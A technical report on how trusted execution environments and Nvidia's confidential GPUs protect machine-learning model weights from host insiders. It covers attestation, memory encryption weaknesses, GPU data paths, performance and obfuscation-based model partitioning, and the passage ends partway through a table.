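# How far trusted execution environments can protect machine-learning models from insiders who control the host

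## What trusted hardware promises and which insiders it faces

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated environment in a computer processor, designed to stop all other software on the machine from reading or altering the code and data inside it. That includes the operating system and anything the machine's administrators choose to run. Intel and AMD both build TEEs into their server processors, and cloud companies rent out these servers as "confidential computing". *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, states the usual promise that data stay confidential and code stays unaltered even if an attacker has compromised the operating system.

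AI developers are interested in this hardware because it could protect model weights, the learned numbers (also called parameters) that a machine-learning model uses to compute its outputs. Weights are easy to copy, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. It warns that anyone who steals them could abuse the model almost without restriction. The weights are exposed mostly through the host, meaning the server with its firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines). Protecting them with a TEE is hard when an insider already controls all of these.

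Secure boot and runtime integrity monitoring usually accompany a TEE. Secure boot prevents a machine from starting software that lacks a valid signature. Runtime integrity monitoring checks that nobody has changed the running code and data.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Model weights can stay encrypted while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) calls these two conditions data at rest and data in transit, and distinguishes them from data in use, which is data loaded into main memory for a computation. Running a model (inference) means multiplying the user's input by the weights, layer after layer, and an ordinary processor can multiply only unencrypted numbers. The weights must therefore be decrypted first, and on an ordinary server they are then in main memory, which the operating system and hypervisor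 can read because they manage it. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious host can copy the weights from there. Stronger disk encryption would not prevent this, because the decryption key has to be in memory too.

Cryptographic methods such as fully homomorphic encryption can compute on data that stay encrypted throughout. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, notes that their performance overhead has kept them from broad use in general-purpose computing. TEEs are a compromise that leaves data in clear text inside the processor package. The processor encrypts data leaving the package for main memory, using a key that no software can read, and decrypts them when they return. Access rules inside the chip keep other programs from accessing the clear text. The owner of the weights still has to trust the chip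 and its manufacturer, but not the whole server.

### SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), released in 2015, protect part of a program, called an enclave, and the developer has to decide which code and data go into it. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), including its operating system. Customers can move existing software into a CVM with few changes, which is why, according to Wilke, recent development has concentrated on TDX and SEV-SNP.

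AMD developed SEV-SNP in stages. According to its white paper on SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020), the first version, in 2016, encrypted a virtual machine's memory, and a 2017 extension also encrypted its processor registers. Both assumed that the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it might contain bugs but nobody was using it to attack the customer. That assumption fails when an insider controls the hypervisor. SEV-SNP instead treats the hypervisor as malicious and possibly working with other untrusted components.

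The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. All three products exclude the host operating system, the hypervisor, and the UEFI firmware, which is the motherboard vendor's code that starts the server before any operating system runs. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde note in *FABRICKED* that Intel and AMD both explicitly exclude this firmware. For SEV-SNP, the trusted computing base consists of the AMD chip, a small security processor on it with AMD-signed firmware, and the virtual machine itself. For TDX, Cheng and colleagues list the Intel processor, an Intel-signed program called the TDX Module, the loaders that start it, a few SGX enclaves that sign evidence for remote parties, and the customer's own software. TDX therefore depends on SGX, and a break of those enclaves damages both.

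The trusted computing base is smaller than a hypervisor and an operating system together, but it still contains a lot of code. Engineers at Google, working with Intel, examined version 1.5 of the TDX Module, which had grown by 34,862 lines to support features such as moving a running CVM between servers. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that could let a hypervisor fully compromise a CVM, and four that could let a malicious hypervisor or CVM leak the module's confidential memory. An attacker needed only software control of the host. Intel has since fixed all five flaws, and the team found no sign that anyone had used them against Google's customers. Customers can check for such fixes because the evidence a remote party receives includes a security version number for each trusted component.

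### The route of encrypted weights into a TEE

Suppose a model owner wants to run a model on a rented SEV-SNP server. Pattern Labs, a security company, and the AI developer Anthropic call such a service a "confidential inference system", whether it protects the users' data, the model or both. Before anything runs, the owner encrypts the weights, puts the encrypted file where the host can fetch it, and leaves the key with a key broker, a server outside the host's control. The owner also builds the virtual machine image and computes its expected measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all.

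The host controls the launch. Its hypervisor passes the starting image to AMD's security processor, which installs the pages in the new virtual machine. The image starts unencrypted, so it should contain boot code and no secrets. As the security processor installs each page, it hashes the page's contents, address and type into a launch digest. Including the address prevents the host from loading pages in the wrong places.

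The next step is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement that code with a given measurement is running in a genuine TEE. In AMD's example, the virtual machine creates a public and a private key, then requests a report from the security processor containing the launch digest and a hash of the public key. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and the version numbers of its trusted firmware, so a chip with old firmware cannot produce the signature of a chip with new firmware. The hash of the public key ties the report to one virtual machine. Without it, a host could forward a genuine report from a CVM and have the secret intended for that CVM sent to itself.

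The owner's side checks this evidence before releasing the key. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the exchange in the company's reference design. An agent inside the virtual machine sends the evidence to the key broker, which forwards it to an attestation service. The service compares the measurements with a list of known-good values and may consult Intel or Nvidia about the hardware. If everything matches, the broker issues a token. The agent presents it with a request for a specific key, and the broker delivers that key to a component inside the virtual machine.

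Software inside the virtual machine can only now begin decrypting the weights. It reads the encrypted weights from memory shared with the host and decrypts them into private memory. During inference, the processor fetches blocks of private memory, decrypts them within the processor package, computes, and encrypts whatever it writes back. A large model also needs a graphics processor, which requires its own protection.

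| Step | What the host sees | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The whole starting image, in clear | Start a different image, or none |
| Measurement | The image, from which it can compute the same digest | Alter the image, which changes the digest |
| Attestation | The signed report on its way out | Delay or discard the report |
| Key release | An encrypted message, its size and its timing | Block the message |
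| Decryption | The encrypted weights and the size of the file | Withhold or damage the file |
| Inference | Timing, the pages of memory in use, the volume of traffic; on some processors also the encrypted memory | Interrupt, slow or stop the virtual machine |

Attestation does not stop the host from launching the wrong software. AMD's slides on the subject describe it as leaving the decision about trust until after launch, when the owner of the virtual machine can withhold the secrets if the measurement is wrong. This works only if the owner checks the report and the signing keys stay secret. Swidowski and colleagues insist that a customer who delegates the check to a third party is still responsible for the decision. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge a report that passes verification for a machine with no protection. The launch digest also covers only the virtual machine's initial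 state, so the owner cannot use it to detect an attacker who takes over the software later.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

For model weights, confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE learns them. Integrity means that the model that runs is the one the owner loaded. AMD's stated integrity goal for SEV-SNP is that a virtual machine reading a private page must either get the value it last wrote there or receive an error. An attacker can damage integrity without learning anything. Yuan and colleagues describe attacks that flip a few well-chosen bits in the weights and leave a network guessing at random on nearly every input.

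None of these TEEs promises the customer availability, the assurance that the service keeps running. The hypervisor allocates processor time and memory, and it can always withhold them. According to AMD, SEV-SNP guarantees that a virtual machine cannot seize the server from the hypervisor, but does not guarantee the virtual machine's own availability. Swidowski and colleagues record the same exclusion for TDX, and NVIDIA does so for its reference design. An owner who mainly fears theft can tolerate this gap, because a server that is switched off reveals no weights.

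Because the host manages memory and timers, it can also watch which pages a CVM touches and interrupt the CVM at moments of its choosing, in some cases after every instruction. Both abilities create side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or the pattern of memory accesses, that reveal secret data. The vendors promise little protection against them. AMD says in its white paper that no hardware mechanism specifically prevents side-channel attacks on the processor's internal data structures, and asks programmers to write sensitive code so that its behaviour does not depend on secrets. Wilke considers that advice workable for a small cryptographic library but unrealistic for all the software in a virtual machine.

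### Three kinds of insider

The word "insider" covers people with very different powers, and the value of a TEE depends heavily on which of them the owner fears.

A host-software insider, typically a cloud administrator with full remote rights, controls all software on the host but has no physical access to the machine. This person can replace the hypervisor and the UEFI firmware, read all unprotected memory, call the TEE's management functions in any order with any input, and give a CVM false information about its devices or the time. Intel and AMD designed TDX and SEV-SNP to resist this insider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets the same boundary. The platform operator launches the virtual machine and keeps it available, but must not obtain unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. If a host-software insider breaks the protection by any means other than a side channel, the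 vendor has a defect to repair.

A physical-access insider has all these powers and can also handle the machine, if only briefly. Some attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory module. One of them, Battering RAM, needs only brief access, its researchers say. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, they have in mind rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, police, and people who tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

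The manufacturers offer much less against this person. AMD's white paper claims protection against a cold-boot attack, in which someone analyses memory chips away from the running machine, but places attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope. After researchers carried out a bus attack on current server memory, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not provide a mitigation because such attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) also left its position unchanged. Cheng and colleagues, working from Intel's public documents, do count people who probe the memory bus among the adversaries of TDX, but add that TDX has no defence against someone who physically returns memory to an earlier state. General guides can be misleading here. The RAND guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that keeps digital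 assets for clients, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but the manufacturers' own documents are a better authority and contradict it.

A trusted-side insider is a member of the model owner's staff who can change the protected code, its signing or the key-release rules. This person may have no access to the host. AMD treats the virtual machine itself as fully trusted, and NVIDIA lists vulnerabilities in the protected application among the things its design does not cover. For example, an engineer could add a few lines that copy the decrypted weights into memory shared with the host. The altered image would have a new measurement, so the key broker would refuse to release the key unless the engineer could also add that measurement to the list of known-good values. In that case, the hardware would correctly attest to the altered code, the broker would release the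 key, and the code would expose the weights without any failure in the processor. Under NVIDIA's division of roles, the provider of the confidential-computing software is responsible for the guest image, the measurement tools and the enforcement of key release, but normally has no access to production keys. That separation is sensible but incomplete, because someone who writes the code that receives the key can expose the weights without ever holding the key.

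### How server processors encrypt memory

Most of the attacks on TEE memory go back to one design decision. Current server TEEs use deterministic memory encryption, in which the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Yuan and colleagues give the general form:

c = P(v XOR m) XOR m, with m = T(a)

Here v is the value to store, a is the address of the memory block, and c is the ciphertext that goes to the memory chip. The function T turns the address into a mask m. P is the encryption function and uses the secret key. XOR compares two bit strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ.

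In a toy version with four-bit blocks, suppose that the mask m for some address is 0110 and the value v is 0011. Then v XOR m is 0101. If P turns 0101 into 1100, a second XOR with the mask gives the ciphertext 1010. Storing 0011 at this address again produces 1010 again. If the program instead stores 0010, the input to P becomes 0100, which P might turn into 0001, giving the ciphertext 0111. At another address, with the mask 1001, the original value 0011 enters P as 1010 and comes out as something else, which disguises the repeated value. But because a value always encrypts the same way at a given address, someone who watches the ciphertext there learns whether each write has changed the value, though not directly what the value is. HyperTheft and TEE.fail both start from this modest leak.

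Decryption reverses the formula using only the key, the address and the ciphertext, so it cannot show when the processor wrote the block. If an attacker copies the ciphertext 1010, waits until the program has replaced it with 0111, and then puts 1010 back, the processor decrypts it to the old value, 0011, and continues. The encryption does not provide freshness, a guarantee that data read from memory is the version written last. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a new server TEE, says that in SGX on servers an attacker can substitute an old value without the processor detecting it.

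The first SGX processors, built for personal computers, could detect when an attacker replaced protected memory with an older copy. They kept a counter for protected memory that advanced with each write, so an old block no longer matched the current counter. The counters took up too much space to fit on the chip, so most of them were in ordinary memory, where an attacker might have rolled them back too. Intel therefore arranged them in a tree in which each level authenticated the level below it, and kept the top level on the processor die, out of the attacker's reach.

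This arrangement scaled badly. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes the options for enlarging the protected memory. Adding counter storage on the die enlarges it only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree multiplies it by eight, but the level itself takes up memory and adds to what the processor must fetch to check a block. These fetches already slowed programs that used much protected memory. An Intel support page gives the old maximum as 256 MB, while the TEE.fail poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues gives 512 MB. Reaching 1 TB from 256 MB would have taken four more levels. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Intel removed the tree and adopted AES-XTS, a standard deterministic encryption mode, which adds only a small delay to each memory access and supports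 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB on a two-processor server.

Removing the tree also removed a defence against software attacks, so Intel had to supply another. Johnson and colleagues describe a marker bit, stored with each line of memory, that shows whether protected code wrote the line. If it did, ordinary software that tries to read the line gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. Trusted firmware also checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same physical location, since a duplicate would provide a way around the access rules. TDX also stops host software from reading or writing the ciphertext, and it can attach a 28-bit authentication code to the data. Wilke points out that the code is stored in the same memory as the data, so an attacker who can restore old data can also restore the matching code. SEV-SNP blocks only writing, because AMD reasoned that encryption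 was enough to protect against reading. After researchers showed that it was not, AMD added ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 server processors.

All these substitutes are access rules, which restrict only software. Johnson and colleagues compare old and new SGX in a table. Against software attackers, the server version keeps confidentiality, integrity and protection against replayed data. Against hardware attackers, it loses integrity and replay protection, and it keeps confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext just once, and not while the system is changing the data.

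## Nvidia's confidential GPUs: how weights reach the accelerator

A large model does most of its arithmetic on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a separate chip whose memory SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP do not protect. On an ordinary server, the host can read GPU memory over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its add-in devices. An owner who protected only the virtual machine would therefore expose the weights as soon as they reached the GPU.

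Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU to close this gap. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company aimed to prevent the host from reading or altering the virtual machine's code and data, and to ensure that an interposer on the PCIe or memory bus would reveal nothing.

Most of Nvidia's confidential-computing system for GPUs is proprietary, and the company has published few specifications. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced the design together from patents, talks, source code and their own experiments. They gave a first account in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and presented the work at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

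The researchers passed one H100 through to a CVM under SEV-SNP, which gave the CVM direct use of the GPU. The only open-source part of Nvidia's software is the kernel modules (the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system), which they modified to log commands, memory transfers and key use. They observed the closed part of the driver by replacing OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, with their own version. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a host-software insider would. None of their experiments extracted any weights.

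### Four engines and a chain of signatures

Nvidia splits security work among several small processors and hardware blocks on the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the hardware root of trust and starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and negotiates keys with the driver. SEC2, the Secure Processor, checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and erases memory. Copy engines encrypt and decrypt data as they move it in and out.

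In Nvidia's patents, the SEC2 engine produces the attestation report, but in a company presentation, the FSP does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless because both engines are inside the trusted boundary.

Secure boot is necessary because the host can write new firmware to the GPU. The FSP's built-in code checks the signature on the FSP's firmware, and on boards with an additional security controller made by Microchip, that controller checks it too. The driver in the CVM then sends the GSP's firmware to the FSP, which verifies Nvidia's signature before launching it. The GSP then verifies and starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this last step and only presume that it involves a similar signature check, so outsiders have to trust Nvidia for it.

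A valid signature shows who made the firmware, but old firmware with a known flaw has a valid signature too. The owner needs attestation to find out which version is running.

### The firewall and the protected region

In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure a device. To measure the effect, the researchers read the whole 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time, on two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned some other value.

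The number of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 in ordinary mode, or 7.94% of the total, to 1,042 in confidential mode. This large reduction is a better measure of the firewall's effect than the conference slides' claim that it hides 99.78% of control registers. That claim overstates the result because, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, a zero can also mean that no register exists at that address. Nvidia has not documented what the remaining 1,042 locations do, and the researchers ask the company to explain why they must stay readable.

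The firewall also prevents the host from directly reading or writing the compute protected region, which can take up about 90% of GPU memory. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, the hardware confines the engine to protected memory, so a program running on the GPU cannot copy weights to the unprotected part. Only engines that encrypt data can move it out of the region.

The H100 also closes several maintenance routes. According to Nertney, it disables the debugging port and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health information. It also disables performance counters, which might otherwise reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Because the hypervisor chooses the mode, the owner should check it in the attestation report before releasing a key.

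### Session keys and GPU attestation

The driver and the GSP set up their keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and both compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. From this master secret they derive 44 keys on the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight logical copy engines, each with separate keys for the two directions of transfer and for kernel and user software.

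The exchange alone does not prove that a genuine H100 is at the other end. To provide that proof, Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into fuses on each chip and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies during manufacture. The identity key authenticates an attestation key, which signs a report on the GPU's firmware and settings.

A verifier, normally inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), requests the GPU's attestation report with a fresh random number so that the host cannot substitute an old report. It then checks a chain of five certificates that leads to Nvidia. The driver supplies some of these certificates, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy to prevent a compromised driver from forging a chain. It also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Finally, it compares up to 64 measurements in the report with Nvidia's reference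 values for that driver and firmware. If all the checks pass, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

Customers can verify the GPU's attestation report locally or through Nvidia's remote attestation service. Nertney warns that an isolated site that verifies reports locally may rely on outdated revocation data. In either case, Nvidia is part of the trusted computing base because it makes the chip, writes its firmware and driver, and supplies the reference values.

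### The journey across PCIe

The GPU cannot read a CVM's private memory, so weights travel through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read. Once software in the CVM has decrypted the weights file, the transfer has three steps:

1. The driver software encrypts the weights again, this time with a session key shared with a copy engine, and places the result in the staging buffer.
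2. The copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts them and writes them to the compute protected region.

Nvidia encrypts traffic over the PCIe link with AES-GCM. Unlike the deterministic memory encryption in server processors, AES-GCM combines the key with a counter that changes for every message, so sending the same weights twice produces different ciphertexts. It also attaches an authentication tag to each message. Sender and receiver each keep their own count, so if an attacker inserts an old message, its tag no longer matches because the receiver's count has advanced. The PCIe link therefore has the integrity and freshness protection that the processor's main memory lacks, and an attacker with a bus interposer has more to gain from the memory modules than from the GPU's connection.

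Besides carrying weights, this link must let the driver send commands, receive error reports and track finished work. Gu and colleagues examined six data paths. An attacker would need only software control of the host to make the observations in the table.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can observe or change | Assessment by Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Requests to configure and manage the GPU, with replies | Message headers and queue positions | May weaken confidentiality and partially undermine the integrity of execution |
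| Memory transfers with the GSP | Small blocks of data | Differences in timing between small and large transfers | Potential timing side channel |
| GPU memory faults | Encrypted error records | A pointer that moves when a record arrives | Low risk |
| Unified virtual memory | Pages moving between processor and GPU memory | Queue pointers and completion signals for SEC2 | Exposes these fields and partially undermines the integrity of execution |
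| Memory scrubbing | Signed commands to erase GPU memory | The commands, and completion signals that it can alter | Possible security risk |
| CUDA | Weights, program code and launch settings | Not established, because the software is closed | Protection partly inferred |

The most detailed finding is that, on the command path, the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers and the table of queue addresses in clear. The table has a recognisable structure, so the researchers could locate it from the hypervisor. When a command takes up more than one slot in the queue, an attacker can infer its type from its length with high accuracy. An attacker could also move the queue pointers, and Gu and colleagues say this could reorder, repeat or omit commands. If this path uses the counters that Nertney describes, a repeated command should fail authentication, so omission is the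 more plausible result. The proposed remedy is to encrypt the headers and pointers too.

Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took roughly the same time because the fixed time needed to send the command made up most of the total. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer might be able to distinguish large transfers from small ones. This is far from learning their contents, and the paper does not connect the timings to any property of a model. The team suggests making all such transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

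Unified virtual memory, which moves pages automatically between processor and GPU memory, needs a more elaborate setup. The driver cannot write directly to the GPU's protected command queues, so it first sends signed commands to SEC2, which sets up 16 launch channels inside the protected region. The driver then submits encrypted work, which a launch channel decrypts and passes to a copy engine. The initial commands to SEC2 are readable but contain no secrets. An attacker could redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 would reject them because they lack a valid signature. The first version of the paper therefore treated this as denial of service, which the threat model excludes. A later version rates it as more serious (see the table) but reports no successful attack.

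The scrubbing path has a related weakness. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes erasing memory are unprotected. Gu and colleagues do not know why Nvidia designed it this way, but they found that newer drivers have a separate signing key for scrubbing, while older ones reused a key from another task.

Weights travel on the CUDA path, named after Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs. The researchers had the least visibility into this path. Using a modified OpenSSL library, they saw the closed-source driver use the copy engines' keys, which fits the three steps above. They could not confirm how the driver protects the details of each program launch, and offer what they call reasoned speculation. The evidence that weights are well protected in transit is good but incomplete.

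The team reported all its findings to Nvidia's product security group. The paper records no reply, severity rating or fix from Nvidia. New drivers and firmware could probably encrypt most of the exposed fields, but SEC2 cannot encrypt, and that may be harder to change on chips already in use.

### Plaintext in GPU memory

Weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory for as long as the model is loaded. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. Nertney says Nvidia considers this memory secure against common physical tools such as interposers and so does not encrypt it. As a result, the GPU computes and reads its memory at full speed in confidential mode.

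The argument is reasonable up to a point. Unlike a server's main memory, the GPU's memory has no socket for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside it. Gu and colleagues say the threat model excludes this attack because Nvidia considers it highly impractical. That would not reassure an owner who fears a well-equipped state. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that RAND's 2024 report requires physical protection in the TEE at the fourth of its five security levels and cites Nvidia's own documentation to show that the H100 lacks it.

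The missing encryption also matters for software attacks, because an attacker who exploited a flaw in the firewall or the signed firmware could read unencrypted weights from the GPU's memory. Access control is the only barrier, and it does not prevent disturbances inside the memory itself, such as the bit flips discussed in a later section. Before a GPU passes to another customer, its firmware must erase the memory and the old keys.

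Nvidia has been inconsistent about physical attacks. In its 2023 white paper, it promised that interposers on PCIe and main memory cannot leak data. Its later threat model lists physical attacks among the threats its design does not protect against. The later statement is more accurate, because a GPU cannot protect the processor's main memory.

### Dependence on the virtual machine

Nvidia's protection cannot operate without a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The driver in the CVM negotiates the master secret, holds the session keys, checks the GPU's attestation and sends the GPU its commands. The CVM's private memory also holds the decrypted weights before the driver encrypts them for transfer. An attacker who can read that memory can take the weights without attacking the GPU.

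Deleting this copy after loading would only partly help. The copy engines also send data from the protected region back to the CVM, because the model's outputs have to leave the GPU. An attacker who controls the CVM could request the weights the same way, and the GPU would encrypt them with a key the attacker already holds. The software attacks on SEV-SNP in Fabricked and StackWarp therefore also threaten models on GPUs.

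Attestation similarly depends on the CVM, because a genuine GPU report is useless if the CVM that forwards it is fake. TEE.fail describes an attack that exploited this by borrowing a real GPU's attestation. An owner has to verify both the processor and the GPU, and confirm that the two reports come from the same machine.

### Blackwell and Rubin

A model too large for one GPU has to run on several. In Nvidia's servers, these GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that passes through switch chips. During inference they mostly send each other intermediate results, but software can send weights over the same links.

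The first Hopper releases allowed only one confidential GPU per CVM. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode that places eight GPUs and four switches in one CVM. Its announcement says the mode measures the switches during attestation but removes NVLink encryption to improve performance. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone able to intercept traffic at the switches or on the links might read or alter it. The attested configuration should shut out an insider who controls the host software, but one with physical access gains another place to intercept traffic.

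Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware on NVLink itself. Nvidia says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support this for up to eight GPUs. The feature arrived some time after the chips. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user reported that NVLink did not appear in an eight-GPU CVM and was told that support would come in a later release. A later post confirms a working system with driver version 590.

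According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for the same driver version show that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the staging buffer. Its planned replacement, Trusted I/O, would encrypt the PCIe link in hardware and let an attested GPU read and write a CVM's private memory directly. Programmers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt, so they would be less likely to leave some unprotected by mistake. But the CVM would have to trust the GPU with its memory, and Intel's version adds work to the TDX Module. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026.

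The Rubin generation extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this at rack scale and says it encrypts every bus. Both accounts describe what the product is meant to do, so they are weaker evidence than an outside examination like the one Gu and colleagues carried out on the H100. A rack-wide domain would remove the unencrypted links of Protected PCIe, but it would put many more components inside the boundary that an owner has to verify.

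### The performance cost

On the H100, confidential mode slows the connection to the GPU much more than it slows the GPU itself. Nertney gives a limit of about 4 GB per second for transfers between processor and GPU, set by how fast the processor can encrypt. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so loading it would take at least four seconds. This delay occurs once if the weights stay on the GPU, but recurs if the software keeps moving them in and out. Inference that does a lot of computation per byte of input therefore loses little speed, while work with many small transfers loses more.

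Nvidia claims that protected inference on Blackwell reaches, at best, 98% of the performance of unprotected inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a study from outside Nvidia, compares confidential and ordinary runs on the same server with B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Only the GPU's confidential mode and the protection of the virtual machine differed between runs. Throughput was about 1% to 3% lower in the confidential runs when the software was configured well, but 30% to 40% lower with standard inference software as supplied.

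| Source | Hardware | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Blackwell | Up to 98% of unprotected inference performance |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 with Intel TDX | About 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 with Intel TDX | 30–40% lower throughput |

The two sources agree about what the hardware can do. However, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in the results even though their test is independent of Nvidia. They attribute the slowdown to two separate causes. The first is a fixed delay for every operation that the processor sends to the GPU, which matters less when the software handles many requests in one batch. The second grows with the share of time that the GPUs spend exchanging encrypted data over NVLink. A single percentage cannot describe both, and an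 operator who expects the 2% slowdown from a benchmark may see a larger one with standard software.

### Other accelerators

Of the accelerators in an early-2026 survey by elsiejang1, only Nvidia's GPUs appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip itself. At an industry workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that the company's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) did not yet support it, and said Google might add it to the roadmap if more customers wanted it. The seventh-generation TPU does have secure boot and an integrated root of trust. Amazon can attest the software on a server before the weights are decrypted, but its protected Nitro Enclaves have historically run only on the CPU, not on its Trainium and Inferentia accelerators.

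AMD's Instinct GPUs come closest to Nvidia's confidential GPUs. They can connect to a confidential virtual machine (CVM) through SEV-TIO, AMD's form of Trusted I/O, which authenticates the device and encrypts the link. According to elsiejang1, the GPU itself has no secure enclave, so this protection depends on the CPU's TEE and on the link.

The survey treats the lack of on-chip memory encryption as the main deficiency of TPUs and Trainium. This is a poor test because the H100 does not encrypt its memory at runtime either. Nvidia's design differs in that the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and can prove its configuration to a remote owner. The survey also relies on public documentation, and manufacturers may have added features later in 2026.

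These differences affect AI developers such as Anthropic, which trains and runs its models on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. If the same weights run on all of them, a thief can target the least protected chip. A developer could keep its most valuable weights on Nvidia hardware, but it would lose much of the flexibility it bought the other chips for.

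## Splitting a model between a small protected environment and an untrusted GPU

An owner without a confidential GPU can still run a whole model inside the processor's TEE, but inference becomes very slow. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports 112 times the normal latency. Phones and personal computers also have little protected memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 16 to 64 MB for Arm TrustZone, a TEE common in phones, and about 128 MB for SGX on personal computers. A single weight matrix of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, takes 112 MB.

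Researchers have tried to get around both limits by splitting the model between the TEE and the GPU, an approach they call TEE-shielded partitioning. Early designs protected only the most sensitive layers by running them in the TEE, and left the rest unencrypted on the GPU. Newer designs disguise the weights, then send nearly all the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU.

Most of this research concerns phones and other customer-owned devices, where the insider is the owner. The owner has at least the powers of a host-software insider and can read all of the GPU's memory and all traffic between the GPU and the TEE. The researchers assume that the TEE is perfect, so the attacks in this section do not depend on side channels.

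### Disguise, multiply, undo

In each layer, a language model multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of weights W. These multiplications make up most of the work, and they are linear, which means that a simple change to W produces an equally simple change in the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe the procedure that this makes possible:

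1. The TEE turns W into a disguised matrix W′ and gives it to the GPU.
2. The GPU computes XW′.
3. The TEE applies a cheap correction that turns XW′ into XW.

Suppose W has two columns, (3, 4) and (5, −1), and the input is (2, 1). The correct outputs are 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 and 2×5 − 1×1 = 9. The TEE multiplies the first column by 7 and the second by 2, giving (21, 28) and (10, −2), and then swaps them. The GPU computes 18 and 70 from the same input. The TEE swaps these back, divides by 7 and 2, and gets 10 and 9, although the GPU has never held the real weights.

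This does not work for steps such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because doubling softmax's input does not double its output. The TEE runs these steps itself, which takes little computation.

The correction must also take much less computation than the multiplication. If the columns of W have 768 entries, the GPU does 768 multiplications for each output number, while the TEE does one division to undo a scaling. This rules out the safest disguise, adding an independent random number to every weight. To remove the effect of R, the matrix of these random numbers, the TEE would have to compute XR, which takes as much work as computing XW. Designers have therefore used four other disguises, sometimes in combination, that take less work to undo.

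| Disguise | Change to the weights | How the TEE undoes it | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | Reorders the outputs | Every column, in the wrong place |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each output | The direction of every column |
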